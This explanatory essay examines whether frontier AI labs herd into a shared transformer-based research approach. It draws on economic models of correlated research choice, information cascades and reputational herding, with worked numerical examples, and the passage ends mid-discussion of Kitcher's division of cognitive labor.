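# Research Herding and Paradigm Monoculture among Frontier AI Developers

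## What frontier AI labs are building and why it matters whether they search alike

A frontier lab is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They compete hard for customers but seem to build their models in much the same way. They train a type of neural network, the transformer, on a very large body of text and other data, and then improve it by rewarding good outputs.

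This likeness might reflect herding, a paradigm monoculture, or both. Herding occurs when several decision-makers make the same choice because they imitate one another or face the same incentives. In a paradigm monoculture, nearly all serious effort rests on one approach, so everyone shares its failures and blind spots. A monoculture need not be a mistake, since everyone may have picked the approach that works best.

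### The common recipe

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. The input is a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the list by a table of weights, sums the products, applies a simple step such as turning negative results into zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. During training, a program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After enough repetitions, the network gives good outputs on examples that were not in its training data. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning which numbers can combine with which, and training sets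 the weights.

The transformer is an architecture that a team of researchers, most of them at Google, published in 2017. A transformer for language cuts text into tokens (words or parts of words) and holds a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. Its distinctive operation is attention, in which each token draws information from the tokens before it. From every token's vector the network computes three more vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query q with the key k of each token up to that point, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

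wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the numbers in a workable range. The token then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight wⱼ. In the sentence "Maria filled the kettle because she wanted tea", a trained network can put a large weight on "Maria" when it updates "she". A small ordinary network follows each attention step and processes every token separately. A large model stacks dozens of these pairs of attention step and small network.

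Attention owes much of its success to hardware. Older recurrent models carried a fixed-size memory forward through the text, so they had to process the first 999 tokens before the thousandth. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which suits chips that do thousands of multiplications in parallel. However, it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

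Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model repeatedly reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token. Its error on each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The error is 1.39 if that probability was a quarter and 0.69 if it was a half. The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label it and the training data can be enormous. By the early 2020s, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), leading models were training on tens of trillions of tokens for more than 100 days.

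What persuaded companies to pay for such runs was the scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's error to the computing power, data or size used. A common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the average prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with unlimited resources, and researchers estimate the other constants from a series of smaller runs. In a well-known fit from DeepMind in 2022, both exponents came out near 0.3, which means that ten times as many parameters roughly halves the part of the error due to limited size. A lab can therefore train small models, draw the curve and forecast the error of a large model before paying for it. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, describe these laws as an empirical recipe for progress, and add that the focus on them has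 led to a narrow way of thinking in which the usual answer is to make a single model bigger. The curve has limits that are easy to forget. It forecasts prediction error, which is only loosely tied to usefulness, and it holds for the architecture and data that produced it.

A pretrained model can continue text, but it needs further training to carry out tasks. Labs teach it much of this ability through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. In one common version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program scores them by checking a mathematical answer or running a piece of code. If two of eight attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. The right attempts are then 0.75 above the average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens in the above-average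 attempts more likely and those in the below-average attempts less likely. When no program can check the answer, a second model trained on human preferences can score the attempts.

These parts depend on one another. The transformer makes huge parallel training runs practical, and the scaling law makes them a predictable investment. Reinforcement learning needs a pretrained model that already succeeds sometimes, because if all eight attempts fail, they all earn the same reward and the model has nothing to learn from. A lab that wants to replace one part has to check whether the others still work without it.

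### The labs and what they disclose

The newest public models as of early December 2026 are only weeks old. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release of Google's latest model on October 13. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* followed in November. Other developers include xAI and Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and ByteDance in China. For 2025, Stanford HAI credits OpenAI with 19 notable models, Google with 12, Alibaba with 11 and Anthropic with 7. The research organization Epoch AI picks the notable models by hand, and the tally reflects how often a company releases models better than it reflects how capable its best model is.

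Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is the clearest published statement of the recipe. It describes the model as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, in which a learned router sends each token to only a few of many small networks, called experts. This lets the model have many parameters without using them all on every token. Google pretrained the model on web documents, text, code, images, audio and video, then applied reinforcement learning with data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. It trained the model on chips of its own design. The card does not include a parameter count.

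Anthropic discloses less. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining on a proprietary mix of public internet data, other datasets and synthetic data, followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning". Its training summary doesn't mention architecture or size. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews these documents as they appear, saw no meaningful change in the equivalent passage for the next release and gave it one sentence (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the earlier Mythos 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. OpenAI is similarly brief. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment".

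This reticence is widespread. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive models, and that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without the training code. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they disclose. IBM scored 95, xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14, and the big developers landed in the middle. The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, shows that Google, OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, Mistral and Midjourney earned no points for information about the model itself. A company can name its architecture and still score zero, as Google did, because the basic indicator combines architecture with size and components. Developers that release their weights for download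 have to reveal the architecture, since outsiders need it to run the model.

The evidence for a common recipe is good for the stages of training, where the three leading labs give matching if sketchy accounts, but weaker for architecture. It is reasonable to infer that the newest Claude and GPT models are transformers. The T in GPT stands for "transformer", and Singer and Garzino Demo assume that today's language models generally are transformers, but the companies' recent announcements do not confirm it. A lab could have replaced many of its attention layers without outsiders knowing. Secrecy can also hide similarities, because labs that look different from outside may be using the same data sources and unpublished techniques.

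### Approach, implementation and product

Whether two labs are doing the same thing depends on whether one compares their approaches, their implementations or their products. An approach is a basic idea about how to solve a problem, and if the idea is wrong, every attempt built on it fails. An implementation is one attempt to make an approach work, and a product is what the customer gets.

The treatment of peptic ulcers is a clear case of a shared approach. Singer and Garzino Demo recount the long dispute over whether excess stomach acid or bacteria caused the ulcers. Early studies favored acid, an influential mid-century study seemed to rule out bacteria, and research on the bacterial idea nearly disappeared. A few dissenters eventually showed that the bacterial idea was right. Rival acid-reducing drugs were different implementations of the same approach, and some were better than others,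 but none removed the infection.

Google's Gemma 4, a family of smaller models that anyone can download, shows how much implementations can vary within one approach. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (El Abd, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents both dense models, which use all their main layers' weights on every token, and mixture-of-experts models. *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, by the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, compares the two largest. The mixture-of-experts version has 25.2 billion parameters but uses about 3.8 billion for each token, choosing eight experts from a pool of 128 and adding one that is always on. It scores 82.6 on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, against 85.2 for the dense model with 31 billion parameters. Most Gemma 4 models pass pictures and sound through separate encoder networks first, but the 12-billion-parameter version feeds them almost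 raw into the main transformer, according to Hugging Face's *Gemma 4 31B*. A competitor could learn from any of these engineering differences, but they offer no protection against a flaw in the transformer itself.

Counting model names is a poor way to count experiments, because a single training effort can produce more than one product. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, according to Anthropic's system card. Fable is on general sale and blocks tasks in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for vetted users.

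Similar products can also rest on different ideas. An ordinary language model writes one token after another. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, starts from a block of meaningless tokens and revises the whole block over several passes until it reads as text, a method called diffusion. NVIDIA, the chip maker that hosts the model, says that each block has 256 tokens and that the model generates more than 1,100 tokens per second on one of its H100 chips. Like related Google models, DiffusionGemma takes in text and images, answers in text and can call outside software, so a user might notice little difference except the speed.

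DiffusionGemma also shows that labs can share one basic idea and differ on another, so any claim that they search alike has to name the idea. Google built it on the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, and it still relies on attention. It might still work if writing from left to right turned out to be a dead end, but it would fail along with the other models if attention did. A single company can also pursue more than one approach. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists DiffusionGemma and RecurrentGemma, a small model that relies partly on recurrent memory, alongside the flagship Gemini line. A firm's research can be broader than its best-selling model suggests, though a small side project is a much weaker test of an idea than a full-scale training run.

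### The question

The most important similarity among the labs here is in their research approaches. If many rivals search independently, several will probably move toward a large advance in small steps, and each will have some warning of what the others are about to achieve. If they all pursue the same approach, an advance from a different one could surprise them all. Economists have modeled when competing firms settle on the same line of research, and AI researchers disagree about whether progress could come in a sudden jump. Both debates depend on how independently the frontier labs search today.

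## Why competing firms may choose the same research approach

Firms can crowd into one research approach without copying each other. In several economic models, each firm makes a sensible choice on its own, but the industry as a whole searches too narrowly because public and private rewards differ. The public benefits when anyone solves a problem and gains little from a second solution, while a firm benefits only from its own success, even if a rival would have solved the problem anyway.

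### When only the best result counts

Sociologists of science have long noticed that separate teams often make the same discovery at about the same time. In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) asked whether competition makes research projects more alike than they should be. In their model, two firms each pick a project from a line from 0 to 1. The closer the projects are, the more correlated their results. The results, x₁ and x₂, are numbers that could measure the quality of a new product. People will use only the better product, so the value to society is max{x₁, x₂} minus the cost of both projects. The firm with the better result collects that whole value and the other gets nothing.

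The source of the trouble is visible in a simple identity:

max{x₁, x₂} = x₂ + max{x₁ − x₂, 0}

Firm 1 adds value to society only when it wins, and then only by its margin over the rival, x₁ − x₂. But the market pays it the full x₁, so it earns too much from narrow wins, which are common when projects are similar. Moving its project further from its rival's would raise the chance that one firm succeeds where the other fails, but the firm ignores the part of that benefit that would go to the rival.

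For example, suppose two firms are seeking a solution worth $100 million, and the conventional project has a 40% chance of finding it. If both firms run that project in the same way, they succeed or fail together, and each can expect $20 million. If one firm moves to an unrelated project that also has a 40% chance, each firm has a 24% chance of being the only winner and a 16% chance of splitting the value equally, so each can expect $32 million. The chance of at least one success rises from 40% to 64%, which is worth $24 million to society. The firm that moves receives only half of this gain, $12 million, so it will move if the unusual project costs an extra $5 million but not if it costs an extra $18 million, even though society would benefit in both cases.

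The result depends on this extra cost. If unusual projects were as cheap and as promising as conventional ones, both firms would spread out on their own. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that costs rise as a project moves away from the middle of the line, because unusual strategies need more materials and other inputs. In another version, all projects cost the same but unusual ones succeed less often, and the firms still choose projects that are too similar. An AI lab that abandoned the transformer would probably face both higher costs and a lower chance of success, because its scaling laws and training methods are tuned to that design.

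Simultaneous discoveries don't prove that researchers duplicate each other too much, since running parallel attempts involves some duplication. An industry can also take large risks while concentrating on a single approach. Dasgupta and Maskin find that, in a large class of cases, the same winner-takes-all prize that leads firms to choose similar projects also leads them to choose projects that are too risky.

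### One experiment or several

*If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) models the shared risk explicitly. An approach is viable with probability π, and a particular implementation of a viable approach works with probability p, so an experiment succeeds with probability πp. There are two approaches, A and B, and everyone agrees that A is more promising. Successful firms divide a fixed prize V, and a firm gains nothing from succeeding twice.

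Suppose one firm has started an experiment on A and nobody knows the result yet. A second firm, which can afford only one experiment, compares two expected payoffs (before costs, and with the same p for both approaches):

on A: V·πA·[p(1 − p) + ½p²]

on B: V·[πB·p·(1 − πA·p) + ½·πA·πB·p²]

The first term in each bracket is the chance that only this firm succeeds. The second is half the chance that both firms succeed, since they would then share the prize.

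If the first firm owns the second experiment as well, it only needs one of the two to work. It compares these probabilities:

both on A: πA·[1 − (1 − p)²]

one on each: 1 − (1 − πA·p)(1 − πB·p)

In the paper's example, πA is 0.5, πB is 0.4 and p is 0.5. If its rival has chosen A, a firm with one experiment expects 0.1875V from A and 0.175V from B, so it also chooses A. The chance of at least one success is then 0.375. A firm with two experiments puts one on each approach, because that raises the chance to 0.40. The two cases differ only in whether one firm or two own the experiments. When two firms both succeed on A, the second firm collects half the prize although its success added nothing. A firm that owns both experiments gains nothing from a second success because it already has the whole prize.

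Ownership affects the choice only when B's chance of success, as a fraction of A's, falls within a certain range. The two-experiment firm tries B if the fraction is above (1 − p)/(1 − πA·p), which is 67% here. The single-shot firm tries B only if it is above (1 − ½p)/(1 − ½πA·p), which is 86%. B is 80% as promising as A in the example, so the two firms choose differently. If B were 50% or 95% as promising, ownership would make no difference.

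When firms all choose the same approach, their shared risk removes most of the benefit of adding more firms. If n labs all choose A, the chance that at least one succeeds is πA·[1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]. That is 0.25 for one lab, 0.375 for two and 0.49 for six, and it can never pass 0.5, because more attempts don't help if A is a dead end. Three labs with fully independent approaches, each with a 25% chance of success, would reach 0.58, which is higher than any number of labs could reach on A. The table shows what happens when some of the six labs move to B.

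| Labs on A | Labs on B | Chance of at least one success | Expected share of the prize for each lab on A | Expected share for each lab on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.082 | – |
| 5 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.091 | 0.133 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.103 | 0.108 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.120 | 0.091 |

A sixth lab adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success if it joins the other five on A, and about ten points if it tries B. But the last two columns show that six single-shot labs would not all stay on A. The first to switch to B would raise its expected share from 0.082 to 0.133, and a second would follow. In this example, the labs would settle with four on A and two on B, where the chance of success is almost as high as with an even split.

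All six labs will stay on A only if it is a stronger favorite. If πB were 0.24, no lab would gain by switching to B on its own, yet moving two labs to B would still raise the chance of success from 0.49 to 0.56. The two-firm result therefore doesn't necessarily hold in a larger industry. Arora and colleagues report that in simulations with more firms and more approaches, a larger share of multi-experiment firms still made the market more diverse and total failure less likely.

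### Evidence from drug development

To test the model, Arora and colleagues used records of 49,866 early-stage drug projects, which 3,845 firms started between 1996 and 2023. A drug acts on a biological target, such as a protein. The choice of target represents the approach, and the preclinical test of a drug against that target, before any human trial, represents the implementation. Each market is one therapeutic class in one year. In the average market, firms ran a total of 11.6 projects on 9.8 targets, or 1.2 projects per firm. They measured the diversity of projects with Shannon entropy, −Σ sₖ ln sₖ, where sₖ is the share of projects aimed at target k. Entropy is zero if every project has the same target and rises as firms spread their projects over more targets.

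The pattern fits the model. Markets in which firms ran more projects each had more diverse targets, and more diverse markets were more likely to get at least one drug into human trials. The size of the effect is less clear, because the paper puts the gain from greater diversity at both 20.3 and 25.9 percentage points without saying which regression produced which figure. Its tables suggest that the lower figure comes from the regression without controls for the number of firms, targets and projects, where the coefficient of 0.239 implies a gain of 20.5 points for a one-standard-deviation (0.857) increase in diversity. The higher figure seems to come from the regression with every control, including new target discoveries and the age of firms. Its coefficient of 0.301 implies a gain of 25.8 points, but it covers only 756 markets instead of 2,503.

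The paper also gives inconsistent figures for how much diversity rises when firms run one more project each. The abstract reports a rise of more than three standard deviations, but the main regression implies 0.76. The smaller figure is more trustworthy, and Arora and colleagues use it in a later conference abstract.

These are correlations, and the paper acknowledges that they can't establish cause. Diversity is closely correlated with the number of firms in a market (0.79), and a market with more firms has more chances of a success whatever they choose. The regressions control for this, but perhaps not completely. The model also implies that individual experiments should fail more often in markets where each firm runs more projects. In the main regression, success rates are about three percentage points lower for each extra project per firm, but the effect disappears once the regression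 controls for new target discoveries.

The paper's main example is Alzheimer's disease. Of 125 projects that firms started between 1998 and 2008, 49 relied on the hypothesis that a protein called beta-amyloid causes the disease, and another 22 relied on the cholinergic hypothesis, which concerns a chemical messenger in the brain. Three approved drugs target beta-amyloid, but their benefits are modest and their side effects can include bleeding in the brain. In 2007 and 2008, Pfizer started six Alzheimer's projects, two of which (33%) targeted beta-amyloid. Eighteen other firms started one project each, and eight of those projects (44%) targeted it. The comparison illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, since it would have reversed if one more of Pfizer's six projects had targeted beta-amyloid.

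The data don't support a simple preference for big firms either. Among firms with a single project in a market, 54.9% of projects were the first to try a target there, compared with 45.9% among firms with several. Public companies, which are usually larger, were no more likely than private ones to run several projects in the same market. In *The Case for Betting on Long Shots*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Arora describes the relationship between startups and large firms as "a complementarity, not a competition". Startups bring in new ideas, and large firms keep known but unpopular ones from being forgotten.

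### Work that rivals overtake before it pays

A firm may also avoid an approach because it could not yet sell the resulting product. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2011) gives the example of vehicle research, nearly all of which went into gasoline engines until the early 2000s, although many people expected a large future market for alternatives. In the paper's model, this happens because someone else may improve on an early invention before its inventor can sell it.

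In the simplest version, a researcher has one unit of time. A share x goes to the technology now in use and the rest to an alternative. The chances of improving them are h(x) and h(1 − x), and an improvement raises quality from 1 to 1 + λ. An improvement to the current technology earns money immediately. In the next period the alternative replaces the current technology with probability s. Before anyone sells anything in that period, another researcher improves on the first one's work with probability v, and the first one then earns nothing more. The researcher's best choice satisfies

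h′(x)·[1 + (1 − s)(1 − v)] = h′(1 − x)·s(1 − v)

Here h′ is the extra chance of success from a little more time. The left bracket contains a payoff today plus a possible payoff tomorrow, while the right side contains just a payoff tomorrow, which the researcher gets only if the switch happens and nobody has overtaken them.

A planner who wants the most valuable output also counts the later improvements, whoever makes them:

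h′(x)·[1 + (1 − s)(1 − v) + (1 − s)v(1 + λ)] = h′(1 − x)·[s(1 − v) + sv(1 + λ)]

Suppose h(x) = k√x, so each extra hour helps less than the one before, and s, v and λ are all 0.5. The researcher's brackets are 1.25 for the current technology and 0.25 for the alternative, while the planner's are 1.625 and 0.625. With this h, the best share of time for the alternative is the square of its bracket divided by the sum of both squares. The researcher gives the alternative about 4% of the time, and the planner would give it about 13%. If v rises toward 1, the researcher's share for the alternative falls to zero while the planner's rises to about 15%.

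Although the researcher and the planner allocate effort very differently, the researcher's choice yields only about 1.4% less value than the planner could achieve, because the current technology supplies most of the value in both cases. The loss could be much larger where knowledge accumulates for decades. Acemoglu's full model describes such an economy, in which moving some researchers to alternatives raises long-run growth only if technologies replace each other often enough.

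The result also depends on the patent system. The gap would close if inventors received royalties from all later work that built on their inventions, but this would be impractical because laser companies, for example, would owe royalties for Einstein's work. Acemoglu's preferred remedy is diversity among researchers. Some are better at the alternative, more optimistic about it or fond of it, so they work on it even when it isn't the most profitable choice, which is an argument for universities and independent laboratories.

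The model only partly fits AI. In the model, an outside event, such as a change in consumers' tastes, causes the switch to a new technology. An AI lab that got a better architecture to work would cause the switch itself and could sell the result immediately. The argument applies better to groundwork, such as an early improvement to an architecture that still can't compete with the transformer, because rivals can often build on that work without paying for it.

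### Crowding into popular problems

Hopenhayn and Squintani find in *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) that competition draws too many researchers into "hot" fields, where the expected return is highest. A newcomer compares its expected return there with what it could earn elsewhere, but ignores that part of this return comes from reducing other researchers' chances of success.

Their example has two researchers, two periods, and two problems worth 3 and 1. One researcher working alone solves a problem with probability 3/8 in each period, and two working together solve it with probability 1/2. If both start on the valuable problem, the total expected value is 2.50. If they start on different problems, it is 2.55, partly because the valuable problem is more likely to still be available in the second period. But a researcher who leaves the valuable problem while the other stays would expect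 to earn 0.90 instead of 1.25, so both stay.

That loss is tiny, but Hopenhayn and Squintani also consider an economy in which new problems keep arriving and moving researchers between them is costly. In a rough calculation with realistic values for patents, competition delivers only 28% of the value of the best allocation. The bias disappears and the market reaches the best allocation if the stock of problems is fixed, researchers can switch between problems at no cost, and they don't duplicate each other's work. For AI, the model is relevant to which abilities labs pursue, such as coding or robotics, but not to whether they should all pursue them with transformers.

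### When crowding is the right choice

Sometimes an industry should concentrate on one approach. Dasgupta and Maskin note that a single project is best if returns to scale are large enough to outweigh the benefits of diversification. Even without returns to scale, it can make sense to devote most attempts to a strong favorite. Suppose A is viable with probability 0.9 and implementations still work half the time. By the condition above, a second experiment should go to B only if B is at least 91% as promising as A. Most failures of A would then come from poor implementation, which another attempt at A may well fix.

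This defense weakens when firms are skilled. If implementations worked 90% of the time, B would need to be only 53% as promising as A, because a second attempt on A would seldom succeed where the first had failed. The defense also weakens as the number of firms grows. If implementations worked half the time, as before, and five labs were already on A, a sixth would do more good on B as long as B was at least 24% as promising. But the lab itself, if it could run only one experiment, would not choose B unless B was at least 83% as promising.

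Private and public interests conflict across that wide range, but the conflict does less harm than the width of the range suggests. If B were half as promising as A, moving one of six labs to B would raise the chance of success only from 0.886 to 0.901. Crowding is more likely when one approach is this strongly favored, but it is also less harmful. How much a monoculture matters therefore depends heavily on how likely the shared approach is to work.

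Transformers have already proved viable for building useful AI assistants, so for that goal πA is effectively 1 and several labs can reasonably refine the same idea. It is less certain that transformers can achieve these companies' more ambitious goals, and a lab that treats the success of assistants as proof that they can will undervalue the alternatives.

### How well the models fit AI labs

The models' assumption that a second success is worth little is too strong for AI, where several companies sell capable systems at the same time and customers benefit from the choice and competition. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) presents a model in which developers divide their investment among abilities such as mathematics and coding, and try to outperform each other on each. In this model, developers with similar production methods end up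 with similar strengths, but a lasting advantage in one area can keep them different. The paper's data from LM Arena, where people vote between models' answers, and OpenRouter, which records model use, show a growing number of developers close to the top, while some keep distinct strengths.

That finding concerns products rather than research approaches. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, two developers with very different production methods end up with products that have almost exactly the same mix of abilities.

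The number of shots a lab gets is harder to determine. A frontier lab can run many small experiments but only a few at frontier scale, where each one is extremely expensive. At small scale, the lab resembles Pfizer and has good reason to try several approaches. Arora and colleagues chose drug development as their test because where experiments are cheap, as in much software development, every firm would try several approaches. At frontier scale, the lab is closer to a single-shot experimenter and will tend to choose the approach that looks most likely to succeed. Labs will therefore probably search broadly at small scale and narrow their search sharply as they approach frontier scale. The harm from this narrowing depends on whether small experiments can identify the ideas that would work best at large scale.

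Arora and colleagues also hold beliefs fixed, to separate their mechanism from information cascades, in which firms set aside their own information and follow others. Real labs learn as they go, and learning can undo the herding in the paper's example. One failed attempt on A lowers the probability that A is viable from 0.5 to 0.33. Another attempt would then succeed with probability 0.17, so B, at 0.20, becomes the better choice. But this works only if firms see each other's failures before they commit. AI labs train their models at overlapping times and have little reason to publicize a failed run. Their successes are very public, and every strong new transformer makes the alternatives look less promising.

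Finally, a lab can change course after a rival succeeds. Dasgupta and Maskin cite a history of the transistor that estimates perhaps 25 organizations could have built one by the end of 1947 just from knowing it was possible. Fast copying makes herding less harmful, because other labs can soon use one lab's discovery, but it can also weaken the incentive to explore. Suppose two firms always split the prize equally, whichever of them succeeded. In the two-approach example, each would expect 0.1875V if both chose A and 0.20V if they chose different approaches, so the bias toward A would disappear. But each would also get half of the other's winnings without running any experiment. With the rival on A, an experiment on B would add only 0.075V to what a firm could get by waiting, compared with 0.175V if it had to win its own share, so firms might explore less.

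Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that if every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and the race would slow to the speed that the labs would choose together. In practice, labs take longer to copy each other. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an AI firm's internal capabilities become visible only after a delay, and a longer delay lets the firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Such a delay would make a working alternative to the transformer more profitable for the lab that discovered it, and would leave the labs that had all stayed with the transformer further behind by the time they found out.

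## How imitation, careers and investors reinforce a shared choice

Firms also learn by watching each other. A well-informed rival's commitment to an approach is evidence in its favor, so a lab may sensibly follow even when its own researchers lean the other way. Managers and investors may have another reason to follow, because a failure is easier to excuse when everyone else failed too. Scientific credit can discourage imitation, since it rewards people for being first.

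### Information cascades

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) gives the example of two neighboring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better. Each of 100 people also has a private tip, all equally reliable, and 99 of the tips favor B. The one person whose tip favors A chooses first and goes to A. The next person sees this, reasons that their two tips cancel out, and chooses A because of the initial 51% belief. Later arrivals learn nothing from that second choice, because this person would have gone to A with either tip. Everyone else therefore reasons the same way, and all 100 end up at A.

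*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyzes how often imitation leads people to the wrong choice. In the basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability p, and sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

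Suppose p is 0.7. Ann goes first and follows her signal. Bob can work out her signal from her choice, so he copies her if his own signal agrees and flips a coin if it disagrees. Suppose both adopt, and Carol's signal is bad. Her signal cancels Ann's good one, leaving Bob's choice as her only other evidence. Bob was more likely to adopt if his signal was good, so Carol puts the chance that the option is good at 57% and adopts. She would also have adopted with a good signal, so her choice adds no information. Everyone after her is in the same position, which is called an information cascade.

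After two people, the chances are:

correct cascade: p(1 + p)/2 = 0.595

wrong cascade: (1 − p)(2 − p)/2 = 0.195

no cascade yet: p(1 − p) = 0.21

If Ann and Bob choose differently, no cascade starts. Their choices cancel out, and Carol is in the same position Ann was. The chance that a correct cascade eventually forms is therefore 0.595/(1 − 0.21), or 75.3%. About a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong option, however many people join them.

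Someone who ignored everybody else would be right 70% of the time, so watching the whole queue adds only five percentage points. If three people shared their signals and took a majority vote, they would be right 78% of the time.

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later work, points out that if Ann's signal is known to be even slightly better than the others', Bob copies her immediately and so does everyone else, so the whole crowd relies on one signal. If Bob is overconfident and always follows his own signal, his choice reveals what he knows, and the chance of ending in the correct cascade rises from 75% to 81%. A lab that overrates its own unusual idea may similarly give its rivals useful information by pursuing it.

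Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on the evidence of a few early choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one piece of public evidence, even if it is slightly weaker than a single private signal, can be enough to make people use their own judgment again. When each private signal has a 75% chance of being right, an average of ten public signals per 1,000 people raises the chance that the crowd ends up right from 81% to 98%. Conformity that comes from shared benefits, such as those of a common technical standard, instead gets sturdier as more people join.

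The rise of the transformer was probably not mainly a cascade, since labs can see each other's successes as well as their choices. A cascade more plausibly explains why labs have neglected some alternatives. Outsiders may learn that no leading model uses a certain design, but they can't tell whether rivals tested it and got poor results or never tried it. Shared software and chips that suit the transformer also give labs a lasting reason to stay with it, so one encouraging result for an alternative would probably not make them switch.

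Similarity among the labs doesn't show how much they imitate one another. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) reserves "herding" for cases where seeing others' decisions changes one's own, and uses "spurious" herding for cases where people respond alike to the same facts. Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that the two may be impossible to tell apart in data because so many things affect an investment decision.

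### Reputation, pay and funding

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that managers who worry about their reputations may copy others and ignore what they know themselves. Suppose Rosa and then Tom each decide whether to back an approach that is equally likely to succeed or fail. Each manager is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, and neither knows which. A skilled manager's signal is right 80% of the time, and two skilled managers always get the same signal, because they see the same part of the truth. An unskilled manager's signal is a coin flip. If an employer assumes that both managers follow their signals, the outcome leads to these estimates of the chance that Tom is skilled:

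| | Rosa made the same choice | Rosa made the opposite choice |
|---|---|---|
| Tom was right | 65% | 53% |
| Tom was wrong | 46% | 13% |

Being wrong alone is far worse for Tom than being wrong with Rosa, since a shared mistake could be the bad luck of two skilled people. If Tom's signal contradicts Rosa's choice, the approach still looks equally likely to succeed or fail, so following his signal gives him an average reputation of 33%, while copying Rosa gives him 56%. An employer who realizes that Tom always copies will learn nothing from his choice and leave his reputation at 50%, which is still better for him than 33%.

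Scharfstein and Stein thought this kind of herding required skilled managers to make correlated mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on their paper, show that it usually doesn't. If everyone is already 60% confident in an approach and Rosa backs it, a contrary signal as reliable as hers only brings Tom back to 60%. He still expects agreement to make him look more skilled. This version fits AI well, because the transformer is already the favorite. A research chief whose large transformer disappoints can point to rivals with the same problem, while one who spent the money on an unproven architecture can't. But the managers in the model care only about their reputations, whereas founders with large stakes in their companies also care whether the bet pays off.

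Pay can strengthen the incentive to imitate. Bikhchandani and Sharma describe a model by Maug and Naik in which a fund manager earns less when a benchmark does better. The manager therefore holds a portfolio closer to the benchmark than someone investing their own money would. A lab whose backers compare it with its rivals at every release is in a similar position.

Those backers may also be following each other. *Herding through booms and busts* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2023) models investors who don't know how good a new technology is and learn partly from how much others invest. This can cause a boom, then a bust if the technology turns out to be unproductive. In a stock market, prices can restrain such herding. Bikhchandani and Sharma explain that if the price rises to reflect what each purchase reveals, the next investor has no reason to copy and will act on private information.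 Herding can return when investors don't know how well informed the earlier buyers were. That seems a realistic worry for AI, where few outsiders can inspect the technology and investors may take a famous investor's participation as evidence that someone has inspected it.

### Credit as a counterweight

Philosophers of science have a more hopeful account, in which personal ambition spreads researchers across different methods. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. X-ray crystallography is more likely to reveal it than guesswork with toy models, so every chemist in his example rationally chooses crystallography, and they still haven't found the structure.

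In one version of his model, n of N chemists use the better method, which succeeds with probability p₁(1 − e^(−kn)). The chance rises quickly at first and then levels off at p₁. The other method follows the same kind of curve with a lower ceiling, p₂. If at most one of the methods can work, the best division is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If crystallography has at most a 60% chance of success, model building has at most a 30% chance, and k = 0.3, the best split of ten chemists is about six on crystallography and four on model building. This split gives them a 71% chance of success, compared with 57% if all ten use crystallography.

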